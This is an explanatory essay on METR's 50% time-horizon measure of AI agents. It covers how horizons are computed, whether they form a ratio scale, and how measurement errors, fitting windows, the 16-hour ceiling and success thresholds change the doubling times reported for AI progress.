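# Time horizons of AI agents as a ratio scale, and what their doubling times mean

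## Time horizons, doubling times and types of measurement scale

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of task that the agent completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the working time that a skilled person needs for the task. An AI agent here is a language model plus software that lets it run commands on a computer, see the results and choose the next step. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

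METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research institute that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for more than thirty models. Its best-known finding is that the horizon of the leading models doubles every few months.

It makes no sense to say that a model scoring 80% on an exam is twice as good as one scoring 40%, because the examiners could have included more or fewer easy questions. Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, and two hours is twice one hour. Horizons therefore seem to permit statements that exam scores do not, such as "this agent has twice the reach of that one" or "AI progress has a doubling time of seven months". Whether they do depends on how METR calculates the minutes and on what we take them to measure.

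### The March 2025 proposal

AI developers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score for each model. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP), METR researcher David Rein said that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until their scores reach the ceiling. Most benchmarks also cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so comparing the models of 2017 with those of 2025 meant looking at scores on an easy old benchmark and a hard new one and roughly estimating the gap. METR wanted a single vertical axis on which to plot models from the whole period.

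Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed human time as that axis. They credit the idea to Richard Ngo, who suggested in 2023 rating an AI system by the span of working time over which it outperforms most human experts. They tested models released between 2019 and 2025 and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the most capable models of the day doubled about every seven months.

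Rein defended measuring tasks by time rather than by the expertise they demand on the grounds that many benchmarks already measure expertise and miss other weaknesses. Models can solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet fail at a chore only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, gives a similar explanation, that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one. If that is right, agents should fail at long tasks more often than at short ones, and task length should be useful to measure.

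### How METR measures a horizon

The measurement starts with a suite of tasks. The suite of March 2025 (TH1) has 170 of them, from three sources:

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them the agent sees four file names and picks the file most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks of between one minute and 30 hours, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A nine-minute example is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour example is to rewrite a slow program for testing stock trades so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics card.
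- RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplies 7 machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. In one, somebody has scrambled part of a neural network and the agent has to repair it.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks so that the trend could extend back to 2019. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and GPT-3, a model from early in the period, fails all of them. SWAA tasks cluster between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes, so the suite has few tasks in between, and success rates jump at the gap.

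METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised another 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a further round of METR's evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated plot includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as some that are more open-ended.

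A task in METR's sense is a single piece of work that nobody can trivially split up, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes the next fault. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current figures, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row. These count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. Without some rule of this kind, anyone could lengthen a task at will by joining copies of it together, and its length in minutes would mean very little.

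Next come the people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's human time. (For two attempts, that is the square root of their product. One very slow attempt pulls a geometric mean up less than it would an ordinary average.)

Then the agents attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now does six runs. Every run is scored as a pass or a fail. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

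For each agent METR now has a long table of human times, with passes and fails beside them. Passes are common among the short tasks and rare among the long ones. The last step is to draw one smooth curve through this table, with the formula

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time of the task, which METR has measured or estimated beforehand. METR fits the agent's horizon *h* and slope β by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so similar tasks count for less. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it turns 0 into one half.

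*h* is called the 50% time horizon because when a task's human time equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, the bracket is 0, and predicted success is 50% whatever the slope. METR can therefore read the horizon off the curve. The slope, β, determines how quickly predicted success falls as tasks get longer. If β is large, success drops from near 100% to near 0% within a narrow range of task lengths around the horizon, whereas a small β makes it decline gradually.

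Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of β = 1, with natural logarithms:

- For a 15-minute task, ln 60 − ln 15 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and σ(1.39) = 0.80.
- For a 60-minute task, ln 60 − ln 60 = 0, and σ(0) = 0.50.
- For a 240-minute task, ln 60 − ln 240 = −ln 4 ≈ −1.39, and σ(−1.39) = 0.20.

So the agent's predicted success is 80% at a quarter of its horizon and 20% at four times its horizon. The arithmetic is easier in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms the formula becomes

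odds of success = (h/t)^β

and at β = 1 every doubling of human time halves the odds: 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, 2 to 1 at 30, even at 60, 1 to 2 at 120, 1 to 4 at 240.

A slope of 1 is at the steep end of the realistic range. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the human times at which predicted success is 80%, are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that gap implies a natural-log slope of between about 0.8 and 1. At 0.8, the agent in the example would have 75% at 15 minutes and 25% at 240. (Kwa and colleagues write "log" without a base. The choice makes no difference to *h*, but it does change the number one quotes for β: a slope of 1 in natural logs is a slope of 0.69 in base 2.)

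The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that take people the same time, some of which the agent can do easily and some of which it can't do at all. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

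### What a horizon is not

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and because they have less to look up.

In a later note for METR, one of the March 2025 paper's main authors described a horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. ("Serial" means one step after another, which rules out the stack of a thousand maths problems.) The description was meant to correct the misreading that a horizon is the length of time for which somebody can safely leave an agent alone. An agent fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. For work where a failure is expensive or hard to notice, the same author thinks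 that automation may need success rates of 98% or more. An employer can infer very little from a 50% horizon about how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops below that level.

### Doubling times

Once each model has a horizon, METR plots the frontier models by release date. On a plot with ordinary axes the points hug the floor for years and then shoot up. On a plot of the logarithm of the horizon they lie close to a straight line, and the doubling time comes from that line. With base-2 logarithms,

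log2(h) = a + b × (release date)

A rise of 1 in log2(h) is one doubling of *h*. If the dates are in days, the slope *b* is therefore the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/*b* days.

In the March 2025 data the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That makes *b* about 0.0048 doublings a day, or a growth factor of about 3.4 a year. As a rough check, GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 reached 110 minutes in early 2025. The ratio is 3,300, which is between 11 and 12 doublings in a little over six years, or about one every six months. The fitted line rises slightly more slowly because it uses all the frontier models, and o3 lies above it. METR's fits to newer models alone give shorter doubling times.

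The doubling time describes the fitted line, so it need not match the change between any two neighbouring models. It is worth quoting only as long as the points lie near a line. They did in 2025, when the exponential fit explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizon. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, which fitted poorly.

If METR had measured horizons in hours instead of minutes, the number for every horizon would be 60 times smaller, and every log2(h) would be lower by 5.9. The line would shift down with its slope unchanged, so the doubling time in days does not depend on the unit used for the horizons. Some other changes to the numbers would alter the doubling time, so it matters what type of scale the horizons are on.

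### Four types of scale

A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is also 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Measurement theory classifies scales by the conversions they allow, meaning conversions to other numbers that represent the same quantity equally well. A statement about the numbers is meaningful only if it stays true under every allowed conversion.

The numbers on an **ordinal scale** represent only order, so they can be replaced by any others that preserve it. For example, the first three finishing places in a race could be numbered 1, 10 and 50 instead of 1, 2 and 3. We therefore can't conclude from the places alone that the runner in second took twice as long as the winner, or that the gap between first and second equals the gap between second and third.

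An **interval scale** allows one to multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and to add any constant (x becomes ax + b). The usual example is temperature in degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount of "hotter". *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses this example to explain that a good measure of AI capability would need equal steps too. Differences on an interval scale can be compared. The step from 10 to 20°C equals the step from 20 to 30°C, and the same steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where they run from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 86. Ratios can't be compared, because they change with the choice of scale. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

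The **log-interval scale** is less familiar, and it matters a good deal for time horizons. It allows one to multiply by a positive constant and also to raise all the numbers to a positive power (x becomes ax^k). Think of the size of a pizza. Going by diameter, a 40 cm pizza is twice the size of a 20 cm one. Going by area, it is four times the size. The two menus still agree about something, namely that the step from 10 cm to 20 cm equals the step from 20 cm to 40 cm. If nobody has settled whether "size" means diameter or area, equal ratios are equal steps, but there is no fact about whether the step is "twice" or "four times". (Take logarithms, and the power turns into a multiplier and the constant into an addition, which gives an ordinary interval scale. Hence the name.)

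Values on a **ratio scale** can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a positive constant, so the unit is arbitrary but the zero point and the ratios between values are fixed. Weight is on a ratio scale, since two kilos of flour is twice as much as one kilo whether we weigh it in kilos or pounds. Elapsed time is also on a ratio scale.

Four models released at equal intervals might score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Saying that the scores double from one model to the next is meaningful only on some types of scale.

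| Type of scale | An equally good set of numbers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 60, 120, 240, 480 | unchanged |
| Log-interval | 1, 4, 16, 64 | half as long |
| Interval | 11, 12, 14, 18 | no constant value |
| Ordinal | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no constant value |

Only a ratio scale determines a unique doubling time. A log-interval scale can still show whether growth is exponential and whether it has sped up, because raising all values to the same power multiplies every growth rate by the same factor. But the number of days per doubling depends on an arbitrary choice of power.

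### Three meanings of "horizons double"

People use the sentence "AI time horizons double every seven months" to make at least three different claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

The most modest interpretation of the doubling time is about **human minutes**. The tasks on which frontier agents succeed half the time take people twice as long as the equivalent tasks of seven months before. Clock time is on a ratio scale, and so is the horizon, because *h* and *t* enter the formula as the ratio h/t. If METR had timed everyone in seconds, each *t* and each *h* would be 60 times larger, but h/t and every predicted success rate would be the same. The claim can still be false if, for instance, METR has timed the wrong people or misjudged the length of its longest tasks, but those would be errors in the minutes and not a reason to doubt that they form a ratio scale.

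A stronger claim is that a two-hour task is twice as **difficult for an agent** as a one-hour task. METR's wording invites this reading. Its page of current figures calls the horizon a measure of a task's difficulty, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would take. This is harmless as a working definition, but the data don't support it as a claim about ratios, because the formula fits just as well if difficulty is the square of human time. Replacing *t* and *h* with their squares and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes a two-hour task four times as hard as a one-hour task. Judged by passes and fails alone, difficulty is therefore on a log-interval scale at best.

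METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that multiplying a task's human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. The method is related to item-response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues adapted the standard model by giving a slope to each agent rather than each task. More importantly for the question of scale, they set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it from the agents' results. Fixing the difficulties in advance makes the method simpler and lets METR compute one agent's horizon without reference to any other agent. It also makes the step from 3 minutes to 30 equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours by definition. In *On the estimation and validity of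 AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Daniel Filan, interviewing Rein, questioned what sort of difficulty time could track. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for people who know how, yet most people would call the equation harder. Rein accepted the point and said that METR wants to leave expertise out and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, a notion he called "mushy". That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is only one part of what makes a task hard.

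The boldest claim is that AI **capability** doubles every seven months. News reports tend to put it this way. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) attributes to METR the finding that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR was more careful in its 2025 announcement, which describes capabilities as increasing very rapidly "in some sense" and adds that the link to real-world impact is unclear. One of the paper's authors later wrote in a note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take more human work to fix.

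Lewis goes further and denies that AI capability has even an interval scale. On his view, every available measure tracks something related to capability rather than capability itself, so a plot of any of them could badly distort the true quantity. If he is right, "twice as capable" is meaningless, and so are weaker claims such as "this release was a bigger step than the last one".

When Kwa and colleagues compare their formula with item-response theory, log *h*, the logarithm of the horizon, corresponds to "ability". On that scale, frontier models have gained a fixed amount every seven months rather than doubling. In the same data, the horizon itself has grown exponentially, doubling every seven months, and its square has doubled every three and a half. All three measures predict the same passes and fails for every agent on every task, so any case for calling one agent "twice as capable"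 as another has to rest on something other than the test results.

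## Which measurement errors change a doubling time

If METR's horizons were all twice too long, the doubling time would not change. An error of the same size that grows with task length could put the doubling time off by 70%, depending on how many doublings the trend covers.

### From the horizon to the trend

Write the trend line with the doubling time *D* in it, counting dates in days:

log2(h) = a + date/D

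Suppose METR's figures exceed the true horizons by the same factor *c* throughout. The line through them is then

log2(c × h) = log2(c) + a + date/D

If every measured horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line sits higher on the chart, but the doubling time *D* doesn't change. The error shifts only the dates at which agents appear to reach each milestone. For example, if the measured horizons are twice the true ones and *D* is 196 days, agents reach each milestone 196 days later than the chart suggests, because they need one more doubling.

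Some of METR's choices come close to multiplying every task's length by the same factor. Thomas Kwa, lead author of the March 2025 paper, wrote in a later note for METR that taking the ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen tasks by about 25%. If that held for tasks of every length, each milestone would come about two months earlier and the doubling time would not change. Kwa thought the most important thing about such conventions was to apply them consistently, and he is right about doubling times, because a consistent bias cancels.

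The gap between two fields of work can also be a constant factor. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, yet METR found similar exponential trends across the fields it compared. A 64-fold gap is six doublings. If each doubling takes 196 days, one field is a little over three years behind the other on the same trend.

Now let the error grow with the horizon, so that METR's figure is *c* × *h*^*k* for some positive power *k*. Then

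log2(c × h^k) = log2(c) + k × a + date/(D/k)

This is still a straight line, so growth is still exponential, but the doubling time is now *D*/*k*. On a log-interval scale, the data don't determine *k*, so they don't determine the number of days per doubling. The ratio of doubling times between two periods doesn't depend on *k*. If *k* is 2, doubling times of 196 and 131 days become 98 and 65.5, and growth in the second period is still one and a half times as fast.

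For any other order-preserving change, the exponent *k* varies across the range. The doubling time at each point is *D* divided by the local value of *k*, so a straight trend becomes curved and has no single doubling time.

A real example is Nguyen and Fithian's curve for converting human time into difficulty for AI systems, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line in log human time elsewhere. If an agent improved at a steady rate in AI difficulty, its horizon in human minutes would grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down again.

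### A twofold error across the whole range

METR hasn't timed people on every task, and it has few attempts for the tasks it has timed. Kwa argues that this has little effect on the long-run trend. Random errors mostly cancel, and the results barely changed when he and his colleagues added random noise to the human times. Errors that grow with task length don't cancel, but the task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a large error is a small part of the total growth.

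The arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose METR estimates the lengths of the shortest tasks correctly but overstates the longest by a factor of two, with the overstatement growing by the same percentage for each doubling of length. When the true frontier horizon grows 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings, METR records 20,000-fold growth, or 14.3 doublings. If the true doubling time is 211 days, this growth takes about 2,800 days, and dividing that by 14.3 gives an apparent doubling time of 196 days, which is 7% too short.

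Kwa similarly says that, at the bottom of the range, it doesn't matter whether GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of half a second or 3 seconds, because the slope of the trend is pretty similar. Drawing a line directly from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which has a horizon of 320 minutes, gives a doubling time of 163 days if GPT-2's horizon is half a second and 196 days if it is 3 seconds. A sixfold difference in the starting horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about a sixth. METR's trend line would change less, since it is also fitted to the models in between.

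### The same error in a nine-month window

In TH1.1, released in January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, at 320 minutes. A rise from 60 to 320 minutes is 2.4 doublings, so the doubling time between the two models is 113 days.

If the later figure is double the true value and the earlier one is right, the time horizon actually rose from 60 to 160 minutes. That is 1.4 doublings at 193 days each, which almost exactly matches the long-run trend, so the corrected figures no longer show the rapid pace of 2025.

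If METR records *n* doublings over some period and one of them is spurious, the true doubling time is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the recorded one. It is 7.5% longer than recorded with 14.3 doublings, 71% longer with 2.4, and 100% longer with 2. If METR recorded only one doubling, the time horizon did not grow.

The error also has to arise inside the window to change the doubling time this much. If METR's overstatement grew evenly over the whole 10,000-fold range, only a small part of it would arise between 60 and 320 minutes, and the doubling time between the two Claude models would go from 113 to about 122 days. Such an error has the same exponent everywhere, so it can't create the appearance of acceleration, though an error that begins only among the longest tasks can.

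In March 2026, METR corrected an error of this uneven kind in its regularization, a penalty added to a statistical fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling. A fall of that size at the top of the long-run trend lengthens the doubling time by roughly 2%, but if only Opus 4.5's horizon fell by that much, the 113-day doubling time would become 130 days.

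The actual reduction for Opus 4.5 was smaller. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, lists Opus 4.5's horizon as about 4.9 hours. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon held at 60 minutes, the doubling time is 119 days.

### Doubling times by fitting window

The doubling time that METR obtains depends heavily on where it starts the line. These are its TH1.1 figures from January 2026, before the correction:

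| Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Models in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | none given (162–223 for the same period on TH1) | at most 14 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | at most 11 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | none given | fewer than 11 |

The counts are upper limits because METR gives only totals. It ran 14 models on the new suite and classes 11 of them as state of the art. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, but used their TH1 horizons to extend the line back to 2019. These figures also depend on the suite, since the same calculation on TH1 gives a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

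Quoting a doubling time without the period it covers can cause confusion. For example, Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months. That plot's headline figure was seven months, and four months is close to the later TH1.1 figure for models since 2023.

A shorter window gives a better measure of the current pace but rests on fewer models and fewer doublings. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. On METR's TH1 figures, the frontier had by then risen from 56 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 138 minutes (GPT-5), only 1.3 doublings. If the GPT-5 figure were double the true value, the error would account for one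 of those 1.3 doublings, or more than three quarters of the growth.

METR's confidence intervals do not account for this kind of error. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing tasks and runs at random from its own data and refitting the line each time. The spread of the results indicates how much the doubling time might change with a different sample of similar tasks. If METR has overstated the lengths of all the long tasks, every redrawn set contains the same overstatement, so the interval does not widen to reflect it.

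### Whether the acceleration is real

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, objected that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts and METR may have systematically over- or underestimated their length. Kwa reports this objection in the same note in which he defends the long-run trend. The two positions are compatible because his defence relies on a wide range of task lengths, and the models of 2025 covered a small part of that range, at the end where METR knows the human times least well.

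METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the other 26. A 16-hour estimate for unfamiliar work could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. If METR has underestimated the lengths of the long tasks, the true acceleration was greater than the chart shows.

But a twofold error in the lengths of those tasks would change the horizon of a model such as Opus 4.5 by less than a factor of two. Its horizon of about five hours also depends on its results on shorter tasks, many of which people have been timed doing. To double the horizon, the errors would have to be larger than twofold or also affect tasks much shorter than eight hours.

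Measurement errors would have to be far larger still to explain away the faster growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, which is 64 times as long. That is six doublings in 560 days, or 93 days per doubling, close to METR's fitted 89. If the Opus 4.5 estimate is twice the true value, there were five doublings, at 112 days each. For the doubling time to be 196 days, Opus 4.5 would need a true horizon of about 36 minutes, a ninth of METR's estimate and well below the 60 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

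Cunningham's objection therefore weakens claims about the pace within 2025 much more than the claim that horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. That second claim looks fairly safe when horizons are measured in human minutes, but less safe as a claim about difficulty for AI systems. GPT-4o's horizon was already between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found difficulty nearly flat, and two and a half of the six doublings took place there. If their curve is right, those doublings required little improvement.

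One check on acceleration doesn't use human times, so misjudged task lengths can't have produced its result. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR examined Anthropic's models using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate covers only one company, and because it compares the periods before and after October 2025, it can't settle whether horizons accelerated earlier in 2025. The ratio of 1.9 measures how much progress sped up only if equal steps on the index are equal amounts of progress.

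### When the gap to real work widens

If time horizons on METR's tasks and on everyday work differed by a constant factor, the doubling time would be the same for both. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the factor isn't constant. He derives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from figures OpenAI published in late 2026 on how often its models succeed at its researchers' tasks, grouped by length. This is after he raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results gives a horizon 33 times longer.

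A factor of 33 by itself is only five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implies. If the gap keeps widening, everyday research work has a longer doubling time than METR's suite, and we can't convert one horizon into the other by subtracting a fixed delay.

Naam's comparison has a weakness on each side. He estimates the METR figure using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, because METR has not placed these models on its chart. Four months is also a very short window, so a modest change in what OpenAI's researchers ask of their models could greatly affect the apparent growth.

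### The 16-hour ceiling

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current figures and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. They are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that the best agents fail. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both easy tasks that a model can do and hard ones that it can't to bracket its ability. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones.

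Without enough failures, the horizon depends on very few tasks. Rearranging the formula for the odds of success gives

h = t × (odds of success at length t)^(1/β)

This example uses a slope β of 0.6 in natural logs, roughly what Metavert's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, and for simplicity treats all 31 long tasks in TH1.1 as eight hours long.

- An agent that succeeds on 60% of them has a horizon of about 16 hours.
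- At 70% the horizon is about 33 hours.
- At 80% it is about 81 hours.

Each step of ten percentage points is about three tasks, so three extra passes, or three broken tasks that METR hasn't caught, can double the estimate. The estimate is also sensitive to the slope, because the formula extrapolates the curve to task lengths where the suite has very few tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already close to this region. Metavert gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. It came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and the central estimates imply a doubling time of 57 days. If we keep Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours and move Opus 4.6 to the ends of its interval, the doubling time is about 20 days at the upper end and 21 months at the lower end. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which,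 as Kwa points out, makes comparisons between them a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Given this uncertainty, Lee thinks the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

A figure above 16 hours is best read as "somewhere above 16 hours", which is too imprecise to fit a trend line through. If METR plotted these models at exactly 16 hours, progress would seem to stop at that ceiling. Plotting the central estimate would make the least reliable number the last point on the chart, where it has the most influence on the trend. Leaving out only the models above the ceiling also creates a bias, because any weaker models released later would stay in and pull the trend down. It is safer to end the fit at the last release date before the frontier reaches the ceiling, though the trend then provides no evidence about growth after that date.

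### New measurements since September 2026

METR logged no update to its page of current figures from 8 May to at least 6 October 2026, when Metavert consulted the data. METR published its updated plot, with the much longer tasks, on 20 November in the post by Kinniment and colleagues.

METR needs longer tasks to raise the ceiling. But very few people will spend weeks on a timed test task, so the lengths of these tasks may again be mostly estimates, and Cunningham's objection would then apply to them more strongly. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian recommended reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks include longer tasks. The November post has an appendix of such diagnostics, and another on how METR estimates difficulty and measures how long people take.

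Switching to a new task suite can also make an otherwise harmless error change the estimated doubling time. If every model's horizon comes out 50% longer on the new tasks than on the old ones, the doubling time is unaffected as long as all the models are measured on the same suite. But if the older models keep their old figures and only the newer ones have new figures, the data will show an extra 0.6 doublings that never happened. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, that alone would cut the estimated doubling time from 113 to 91 days. METR can avoid this by running several older models on the new tasks, as it did for TH1.1.

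## The success threshold and the rule for counting a success

METR's headline horizons use a success rate of 50%, which is too low for most employers. METR also plots 80% horizons on its page of current figures, and in principle any other rate could be used. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon at success rate *q* as the time humans take to complete tasks that an agent completes with probability *q*. This definition works for any curve on which success falls steadily as tasks get longer.

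A higher threshold always gives a shorter horizon. It also gives a different doubling time if newer agents have flatter or steeper success curves than older ones.

### Horizons at other success rates

With *p* for the success rate and natural logarithms, the formula for the odds of success is

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at success rate *p*:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so

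80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

An agent with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. At a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the slope is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, so anyone can use the two published horizons to check whether an agent's slope is at most 1.

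In base-2 logarithms, the same formula becomes

log2(80% horizon) = log2(h) − 2/β

where β is still the natural-log slope. If every agent has the same slope, 2/β is a constant. The 80% trend line then runs parallel to the 50% line, a fixed number of doublings below it, and both have the same doubling time. The same holds at any other threshold, with a different constant in place of the 2.

If two agents have different slopes, the number of doublings between them depends on the threshold. Doubling times therefore agree at every threshold, for any pair of agents, exactly when all agents have the same slope β. A trend line fitted through many agents can have the same doubling time at every threshold even if their slopes differ, because random differences can cancel out. This only requires that 1/β doesn't trend up or down with release date.

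In an example with made-up agents, the frontier's 50% horizon grows from one hour to eight over one year, while the slope falls from 0.87 to 0.585.

| Threshold | Start of year | End of year | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 hours | 86 hours | 17-fold | 89 days |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 480 minutes | 8-fold | 122 days |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 45 minutes | 3.7-fold | 194 days |

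All three doubling times are correct for the same agents on the same tasks, but "AI horizons double every four months" is true here only at the 50% threshold. For someone who needs 80% reliability, progress is less than two thirds as fast.

The slope affects the horizon's doubling time even when all agents share the same slope. Since the odds of success are proportional to *h*^β, the doubling time of the horizon is β times the doubling time of the odds. Suppose agents' odds of completing any given task double every 12 months. Their horizons then double every 12 months if the slope is 1, but about every 7 months if it is 0.6. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI performance on labour-market tasks, also notes that its doubling times depend on the slope of the logistic curve. Its preferred measure of the speed of progress is the change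 in success rates on tasks of a given length.

### Measured 80% horizons

The slopes in the example are realistic. A slope of 0.87 makes the 50% horizon about five times the 80% horizon, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025. The slope of 0.585 is from Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that model's 50% horizon on the TH1 suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This estimate is almost eleven times the model's 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

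Kwa and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled every 204 days at the 80% success threshold and every 207 days at 50%. The difference is well within the margin of error. On those trend lines, the ratio between the two horizons changes by only about a tenth in six years.

A flatter curve at the end of the trend would have little effect on that long-run agreement. If the ratio of the two horizons went from 5 to 11, the 80% trend would lose about 1.1 doublings. That loss would lengthen the doubling time by roughly a tenth over the 12 or 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, but by 60% over the three doublings in the example.

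The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has calculated a doubling time for the 80% time horizon from METR's more recent results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for frontier models from OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) onward, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

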